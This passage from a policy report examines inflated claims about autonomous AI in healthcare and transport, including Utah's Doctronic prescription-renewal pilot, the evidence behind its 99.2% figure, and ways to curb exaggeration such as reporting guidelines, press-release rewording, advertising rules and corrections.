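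The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, covers prescription renewals for 192 drugs, from vitamins to antidepressants and blood thinners. The state agreed not to enforce, for 12 months, the licensing rules that would otherwise forbid software to authorise renewals. Patients can still sue if the software harms them. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

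The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

#### The study behind the agreement

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited a study in which its software's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of cases. The state incorporated the proposal into the agreement that lets the software renew prescriptions, but the agreement doesn't show how much weight officials gave the figure. Medical Economics (2026) reported that regulators described the programme as a controlled experiment.

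*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 online urgent-care visits from one week in March 2025. It did not test prescription renewals. The most common complaints were sinusitis, flu and bronchitis. Each patient first chatted with the software, which wrote up a diagnosis and plan, and then saw a clinician by video.

The clinicians received the software's notes before they saw the patient. Some may have adopted its suggestions, which would raise the rate of agreement even where both were wrong. A language model then classified the two plans as compatible in 496 cases. Compatible plans could still differ a good deal. The average score was 6.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 for how similarly a clinician would interpret the two sets of notes.

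The main diagnoses matched in only 81% of cases. One doctor reviewed 97 cases that the model had counted as mismatches and preferred the software's note in 35 and the clinician's in nine. The doctor could tell from the style which notes came from the software. In another 36 cases the diagnoses were actually the same, and in 17 the doctor couldn't decide which note was better. The abstract describes all 53 of these cases as equivalent, which overstates the finding for the 17 undecided ones.

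All eight researchers belonged to Doctronic's research group. They called the study the first large-scale validation of "an autonomous AI doctor". Doctronic changed this to "a fully autonomous AI doctor" on its website, in *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians in Real-World Test*. The software took the history and wrote the notes by itself, but a clinician saw every patient afterwards.

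On the five-part check, the study therefore differs from the programme's third phase in task, setting and human role, lacks an independent comparator, and doesn't report whether patients recovered. It is reasonable evidence that the software can conduct a medical interview and produce a plausible plan, but it provides little evidence about whether someone's blood thinner is still safe for them.

#### What the state said and what critics heard

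Utah partly made up for this weak evidence by having a doctor approve every renewal at first. Under that arrangement the software only makes recommendations, and the study is adequate evidence for a trial of software in that role. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, called the programme a "measured step into autonomous medicine".

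The state's publicity was less measured. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the Utah Department of Commerce said that Doctronic would become "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills" and called its platform "autonomous", though it also promised to keep clinicians at the centre of care. In July, Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) reported that Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions "without a doctor". The agreement allows this in later phases, but the programme was still in its first phase.

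On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state, signed a letter urging it to suspend the programme. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that the programme was safe because a doctor reviewed every decision. That was a reasonable argument for the first phase, but the board feared the third phase, in which the software is meant to authorise renewals independently. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

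The dispute seems to have improved oversight. The office in charge of the programme set up a joint working group with the board and started an independent review of the data. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should need access to the patient's existing health record. It made the right comparison, which the 99.2% study had not made, between the programme and ordinary practice, where prescribers also often renew drugs with incomplete information.

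#### The first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results of the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The software declined to renew in the other 28%, and doctors considered 31% of these refusals too cautious.

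The software was fairly cautious. Out of 100 requests, it recommended about two renewals that neither doctor approved and held back about nine that a doctor would have allowed. But the sample was small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. They also judged each case mainly from what the software had collected, so they might not have noticed if it had failed to ask something important.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the software had found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

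The size of each phase limits what doctors can learn from it. If they found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients with one renewal each, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the calculation used for the gallbladder robot. If they still found none after 1,250 patients, that upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance of seeing none would be 78% (0.999²⁵⁰) in the first phase and 29% in the first two phases together. In the third phase, doctors reviewing 5% of renewals would see only one in 20 of the dangerous ones, though patients and pharmacists might report others.

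Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires them to review every decision. Either the plan has changed or the article confuses two phases. If the plan has changed, doctors would check about 100 of the 1,000 patients' cases, which could weaken the plan further.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, also said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This may be sensible, since needless refusals delay treatment, but the good results of the first phase came from the more cautious version. A version that approves more would have to distinguish the roughly nine needless refusals from the 19 or so that doctors supported, and only a new round of full review could show whether it does. The agreement lists what the company must measure but doesn't set a score that the software must reach before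 review is reduced.

In October 2026 Utah expanded its health AI experiments. Three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), which addresses a weakness of the first pilot, whose early results came from the company's own doctors.

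### A translation service for emergency calls

Utah asked for data, but when a city in Ohio bought an AI service that lets people text the emergency number in 55 languages, the staff who introduced it had received no evaluation of how well it translated. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe visiting the call centre in September 2025 with colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali.

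Both colleagues had trouble using the service. The only Arabic it handled was Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters. A human dispatcher reads every translated message but usually can't tell whether the translation is right. The person texting isn't told that software is translating.

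A local news report suggested that fear of language barriers when calling for help "may soon be a thing of the past". The claim that the service supports 55 languages was true in a narrow sense, but speakers of those languages may not be able to use it in an emergency. The visit was an informal test of two languages, so the service may work better in others. The service also didn't replace the human interpreters who help with voice calls, and a poor translation may be better than none for someone who can't speak safely. The researchers don't show that the news coverage or advertising persuaded the city to buy the service, only that those responsible for it had little other information.

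### Federal rules and proposals

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would go further than Utah. It would allow AI to qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises this and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the software. The bill is a short amendment to existing law and cites no study, so nobody can trace it to a particular inflated claim. It leaves the FDA to decide what evidence is needed, and the FDA sometimes clears devices without clinical data, as it has with surgical robots.

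Under a 2016 law, the FDA does not regulate some software that advises doctors as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance for programs that give a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate. Being able to check the basis of a recommendation helps, but the skin disease experiment with CORA showed that it doesn't guarantee doctors will catch a mistake.

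For driverless cars, federal law lets regulators exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year from safety standards, some of which assume a human driver. A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would raise the limit to 90,000 and require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that their vehicles are safe. Waymo's crash record is good evidence for letting Waymo expand, but it isn't evidence about other companies' cars. A safety case from each manufacturer could provide that evidence if someone outside the company checks it.

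All such rules depend on a clear idea of who is in control. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States about "agentic" AI in healthcare, meaning systems that pursue a goal over several steps. The interviewees disagreed about what "agentic" meant, and described systems that were sold as autonomous but worked under almost complete human oversight. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this mismatch is. Some legal scholars want liability to depend on how autonomous a system is. A company could then advertise autonomy to buyers but blame the supervising doctor when something goes wrong.

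### Forecasts that were too low

Policymakers who have learned to distrust AI companies may underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and their overestimates were slight.

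| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
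| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024) | OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for having made early forecasts that were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old and new rates. Todd also didn't fully appreciate that steady progress can mean repeated doubling. If a system's score rises from 2% to 4% in a year and keeps doubling annually, it will reach 8% the next year, rather than 6%, and 16% the year after.

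Most of these measures concern mathematics, programming and revenue, and none concerns surgery, patients or roads, where progress also depends on hardware, trials and regulators. The same forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output. Hinton's prediction about radiologists was too optimistic, although it also came from an expert extrapolating a trend. AI has recently improved at computer-based tasks faster than people expected, but that doesn't mean hospitals will adopt it equally fast.

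Todd suggests that developments company leaders predicted for the next six months have usually taken six to 18 months. This is a useful correction for forecasts about language models, but it would have failed for Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which owners still have to supervise after ten years.

### The cost of waiting

Delay can harm people too, though this harm is harder to see because nobody can identify the patients or passengers whom the delayed system would have saved. If Waymo's record held for additional driving, its taxis would prevent about 20 crashes with serious injuries or deaths for every 100 million miles they took over from average human drivers. A screening programme that ignored the MASAI results would keep assigning radiologists, who are in short supply, to readings that may be unnecessary.

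All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of their area, according to Doctronic's proposal. The Utah Department of Commerce says up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental healthcare. Someone who runs out of medicine and can't get an appointment may stop taking it.

Claims about the harm caused by delay can also be inflated. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting prescriptions. Together these figures would imply that this difficulty causes 37,500 deaths a year. But Pavelle's examples of it include not being able to afford the drug, which faster renewals don't solve. The programme has not yet been shown to prevent any of these deaths, so 37,500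 can't be taken as the number of deaths that suspending it would cause.

A government can both overestimate the current product and underestimate the next one. Utah accepted a proposal that cited a 99.2% figure from a study that didn't test renewals. If the state had responded to the criticism with a permanent law requiring a doctor to approve every renewal, it might have blocked a later version that was safer than ordinary practice. Medicare's rule that a physician must do the final reading of every scan has a similar weakness, because it makes no exception for software that has been shown to work in trials.

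In 2026, Tesla gave policymakers reason to guard against both overestimating and underestimating autonomy. In February, California made the company stop calling its driver assistance "Autopilot" because the cars it sold needed a driver. By September, Tesla was running taxis without steering wheels in Texas, and federal regulators had to work out how standards written for cars with manual controls applied to them. A lawmaker who had concluded from the California case that Teslas can't drive themselves would have been unprepared for the Texas taxis.

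## Which corrections work

The best evidence on preventing inflated claims comes from a randomised trial of press releases, in which more careful wording slightly improved news headlines with no detectable loss of coverage. Reporting guidelines for papers make omissions easier to spot, but researchers often follow them only in part. Regulators have made companies drop specific advertising claims, though nobody appears to have measured the effect on customers. Corrections after publication change beliefs, but many original readers never see them.

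### Reporting guidelines for papers

STARD-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2025, is a checklist of what studies of the accuracy of diagnostic software must state. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a study plan that paraphrases all 40 items, researchers must name the intended user and the expertise that person needs, state whether the study was prospective, and analyse the software's errors. No item deals specifically with the doctors whose performance is compared with the software's. The "reference standard" that researchers must report is the method for establishing the right diagnosis, not those doctors. A strict editor might treat the doctors as a second test that the researchers have to describe. Otherwise, a team could probably satisfy every item without reporting whether the doctors were allowed to look anything up.

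Two other guidelines go further on the human role. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to CONSORT, the general checklist for randomised trials. Researchers have to explain how people and the software worked together on the input data, and how the output contributed to decisions. DECIDE-AI covers the first use of a system in live care. Its checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, includes the intended users, the current standard practice and human factors, meaning how people work with the system. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends that researchers in that field record from the start how clinicians review and override a model, instead of waiting until they have established its accuracy.

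In a 2024 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Drogt and colleagues asked authors, editors and reviewers to ensure that any claim of AI outperforming doctors is specific, put in context and supported by evidence. According to VPH Institute's *The trouble with AI beats doctors stories*, they considered such claims highly uncertain, largely because researchers often test models under unrealistic conditions. Nobody appears to have measured how many papers follow their guidance.

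*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of potentially dangerous AI capabilities in chemistry and biology, shows what an item on comparators could look like. It requires developers who compare a model with people to report the people's scores and any important differences between the two tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends removing such differences by giving people and machines the same instructions and the same access to tools.

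A test can give doctors and an AI equal conditions and still not reflect how doctors normally work. Microsoft defended barring doctors from reference works as a fair test of "raw human performance", but doctors can normally consult them. A paper needs to report both how the doctors' test differed from the AI's and how it differed from the doctors' usual work.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, would prefer to stop comparing AI with doctors and concentrate on tools that make good doctors better. That suits software that advises a doctor. But replacing one of the two readings in a screening programme with software still requires knowing how the software compares with a radiologist.

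#### How well researchers comply

Two reviews checked published trials against CONSORT-AI. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 trials of medical AI. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports of trials of generative AI, nearly all of it language models.

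| What the paper should report | Martindale and colleagues | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How people and the AI worked together on the input, and the expertise needed | 97% | 34% |
| How the output contributed to decisions | 100% | 51% |
| Analysis of the AI's errors | 77% | 36% |
| Whether and how others can access the AI or its code | 42% | 42% |
| Which version of the AI the researchers used | 20% | 23% |

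The large differences come partly from the scoring. Martindale and colleagues counted items that didn't apply to a trial as fulfilled. Ko and colleagues gave credit only if a paper answered every question they had derived from the item. When Ko and colleagues gave partial credit instead, the score for working together rose from 34% to 69%. Many papers therefore describe the human role, but incompletely.

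The low figures for reporting the version are more worrying, because the two reviews agree on them despite scoring differently. A reader who doesn't know which version the researchers tested can't tell whether the result is out of date.

Ko and colleagues also found that all 23 reports of trials of tools for clinicians explained how the output contributed to decisions, compared with only 6 of 38 for tools for patients and the public. Yet lay people probably need more help to interpret an answer, as the British chatbot trial suggested. Similarly, Fan and colleagues found that studies of medical AI agents assess clinicians' oversight less consistently than accuracy.

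In Ko and colleagues' review, the nine papers that cited CONSORT-AI fully reported 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the others. This doesn't prove that the guideline made the difference, since careful researchers are more likely to use one. The older CONSORT checklist, introduced in 1996, offers some encouragement, since it has significantly improved trial reports according to *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*.

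Journals could do more to enforce CONSORT-AI. Martindale and colleagues found that only 3 of the 52 journals in their sample required or recommended it in 2023. Few journals may require or recommend STARD-AI either, and according to *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, STARD-AI's length may deter researchers.

Full compliance with a guideline wouldn't prevent an inflated headline. Microsoft's researchers disclosed that the doctors had worked without references, but most news outlets left this out. Following a guideline makes the facts available to a careful journalist, but doesn't ensure that they appear in the title or the press release.

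### Rewording press releases

Sumner and colleagues found that exaggerated health news tends to follow exaggerated press releases, but they could not show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested whether they did by changing releases before they went out. Nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders sent the researchers drafts of 312 releases about health research.

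The researchers randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups:

- In 64 drafts, they matched the headline and main claim to the evidence. If a study had found only a correlation, for example, "drinking wine increases cancer risk" became "drinking wine may increase cancer risk".
- In 79, they added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect.
- In 80, they made both changes.
- In the 89 control drafts, they replaced a harmless word with a synonym, such as "beverage" with "drink".

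The team changed a draft only where necessary, and the press offices could accept, edit or reject each change. The team then collected 2,257 news stories, which two people coded without knowing which group each story belonged to.

The first pair of columns in the table compares the stories by random assignment, regardless of what the press office did with the suggestion. The second pair compares them by what the release contained when the office issued it.

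| News stories in which | Change assigned | Not assigned | Careful wording in the final release | No careful wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| the main claim matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| a statement about cause and effect appeared | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

Of the three randomised differences, only the one for headlines was statistically significant. It came from the releases assigned both changes, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the control group. With the matched wording alone, the figure was 49%, but the trial was too small to compare individual groups reliably.

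The differences in the last two columns are much larger, but randomisation doesn't rule out other causes for them. For example, a press office that writes carefully may also handle studies that are easier to report accurately. Adams and colleagues point out that the connection between press releases and news is at least well understood, because journalists read the releases.

The randomised comparison was also unlikely to show a large effect. Many drafts were already cautious, and the offices accepted only 41% of the suggested headline changes. With the intervention, 76% of the headlines on releases matched the evidence, compared with 70% without it. A six-point difference between the releases was unlikely to produce a much larger one in the news, so the four-point difference there is a respectable result.

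#### Did caution cost coverage?

Journalists covered 55% of the releases assigned matched wording and 55% of the others. The 95% confidence interval is consistent with coverage of about 46% to 61% with matched wording, so a moderate loss remains possible. Coverage was 53% for releases assigned an added statement and 56% for the others, which was also not a significant difference. Journalists covered 66% of the releases that actually contained such a statement when issued, compared with 52% of the rest. Press officers who leave out caveats for fear of losing coverage therefore have little evidence to support that fear.

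The people who write press releases also seem to accept caution. Before the trial, fewer than 10% of these offices' releases on observational studies contained an explicit caveat about cause and effect. The share was over 30% in the drafts they submitted and about half after the researchers suggested changes. The offices knew they were taking part in a trial, so some may since have gone back to including fewer caveats.

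The trial didn't cover claims about AI. Adams and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other kinds of caution, because journalists seemed to respond to how confident a release sounded, whatever the study's design. If they are right, a university that changed "without human help" to "without a surgeon steering it" in a press release would change some headlines too. The main claim is the best place for such a limit, because when a release put a statement about cause and effect further down, four out of five news stories left it out.

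### Software that compares a release with its study

A press office could also have software check a draft against the paper. Wright and Augenstein (*Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, 2021) built a program that compares the main conclusion of a release with that of the study's abstract and labels the release as exaggerating, matching or downplaying the study. They used 663 pairs of releases and abstracts that experts had rated for the two British studies of health news. The release matched the study in 406 pairs, exaggerated it in 144 and downplayed it in 113, so understatement was not much rarer than exaggeration.

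The best version of the program had an F1 score of 47%, compared with 29% for a conventionally trained program and the roughly 25% a program would get by answering "match" every time. That is still far too low for a press office to rely on. Part of the difficulty, according to Wright's *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2022), is that fact-checking software usually decides whether a statement is true or false, whereas science news often changes a finding only subtly.

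Language models have improved a lot since then, and recent work suggests that how people use them matters as much as how capable they are. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, gave models 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgment, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified 98% of the questions as unstudied, but its ordinary answers said so plainly only 8% of the time. The models also overstated what related papers had established, though they recognised most of these overstatements when asked to check each paper's full text separately. When Zyskind assembled answers from such separate checks, the share that plainly called the question unstudied rose from 8% to 95%. A press officer should therefore probably have a model check each claim in a release against the full paper, one at a time, rather than just ask whether the release is accurate.

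An automatic checker can also raise too many alarms. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers asked three open models whether published articles contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost all of them, and the answers depended much more on the model than on the journal. These models are small by current standards, but the test shows why a press office should first try a checker on releases it knows to be accurate.

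Comparing a press release with an abstract can also miss exaggeration because the abstract may itself exaggerate. A program that compared the Johns Hopkins release with the abstract of *SRT-H* would have found the words "fully autonomously" in the abstract. It would have had to check the methods to identify who loaded the clips. No published test appears to measure how well software detects a change in the human role or the setting.

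### Advertising and product names

The law is the main check on advertisements, since no journal editor reviews them. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company DoNotPay of misleading customers about what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the software's work was as good as a human lawyer's. An order that became final in February 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The order lets DoNotPay keep selling the software but bars it from advertising that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

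Also in September 2024, Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious false statements) of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general said that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures. By the calculation used for the gallbladder robot, supporting a rate that low would require checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors.

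Regulators of cars have focused on particular words:

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Carmakers and dealers may not name or describe driver assistance in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car is autonomous | In force since January 2023 |
| China | The industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" | Announced in April 2025, after a fatal crash of a Xiaomi car |
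| United Kingdom | Only vehicles authorised as self-driving may be marketed with certain protected terms; misleading drivers about the need to watch the road is a separate offence | Passed in 2024; the government consulted on the terms in 2025 and planned to have the whole act in force in the second half of 2027 |

One advantage of the British rule is that it reserves words such as "self-driving" for cars they accurately describe. Buyers could then trust the term in an advertisement, and companies whose cars need no driver could still use it.

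Enforcement can change a product's name, but it can be slow. Tesla's removal of "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing took about five years, even though the head of the California DMV had described the necessary changes as "simple steps" that other carmakers had managed to take.

No study seems to have tested whether any of these measures changed what customers believe or do. The nearest evidence is the AAA experiment, in which a different name and emphasis changed how closely people supervised the same car. It suggests a naming rule could make drivers more attentive. But drivers also hear about their cars from friends, news reports and videos, which rules on advertising hardly affect. A new name also has little effect on someone who bought the car under the old one, unless the maker has to notify existing owners, as DoNotPay had to notify its subscribers.

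### Corrections after publication

A correction can still change its readers' minds after a false claim has spread. In a 2021 paper, the political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. On average, the fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

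Psychologists have found that people often continue to rely on a claim after reading that it is wrong, a pattern called the continued influence effect. Corrections tend to work better if they replace the false explanation with another one. For example, a reader who learns only that the US Air Force denied the story of a simulated drone killing its operator may suspect a cover-up. A correction can explain where the story came from by adding that a colonel had described a thought experiment as if it had happened.

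The bigger problem is that corrections may not reach the people who need them. In an experiment, the researchers make sure that participants see the correction, but ordinary readers have to come across it. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler compared Americans' web browsing during the 2016 election campaign with the fact-checks published at the time, and found that the fact-checks almost never reached the people who had read the false articles. That research concerned politics, and readers of technology news may be less attached to a false story. Still, the Libyan drone story acquired new and more dramatic details in 2022, a year after several outlets had explained how little the UN report established.

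A correction to the original online article reaches everyone who finds the article later, but not people who have already read it or websites that have copied it. This is a strong reason to correct the press release before journalists see it.

### Three headlines rewritten

A headline has no room for all five parts of a claim, but it can still be accurate if it includes whatever a reader would otherwise get wrong. For each of three cases, the table shows a published headline, an accurate alternative and a version that understates the evidence.

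| Published | Rewritten | Too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous robot surgeon removes organs with 100% success rate | Robot does key stage of gallbladder surgery by itself on eight pig organs | Robot helps surgeons practise on pig organs |
| Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate | Microsoft AI solves 83% of hard written cases, generalist doctors 36% | Microsoft AI does well in medical quiz |
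| AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya | Drone that can attack without operator link used in Libya, UN experts report | Libyan killer-robot story was false |

The first headline corrects the task with "key stage" and the setting with "pig organs". It replaces the percentage with the number eight, so readers can see how small the test was. It keeps "by itself" because nobody steered or corrected the robot. The first paragraph should mention the people who prepared the tissue and loaded the clips. The weak version describes the robot as an assistant, which leaves out what it achieved.

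The second headline replaces a ratio with the two scores behind it. It uses the 2026 comparison, in which doctors could look things up, because most readers will assume they can. The headline therefore needs no separate caveat about references. "Written" shows that there were no live patients, and "generalist" shows that the software wasn't compared with specialists. Readers can still see the gap of 47 percentage points, which "does well in medical quiz" would hide.

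The article's first sentence should say that the drone "can" attack without an operator's command, because the UN Panel described only how the weapon was programmed. It should add that nobody has published evidence that the drone chose a target by itself or killed anyone. Calling the story false would also be unsupported, since the drone may have attacked someone without such a command.
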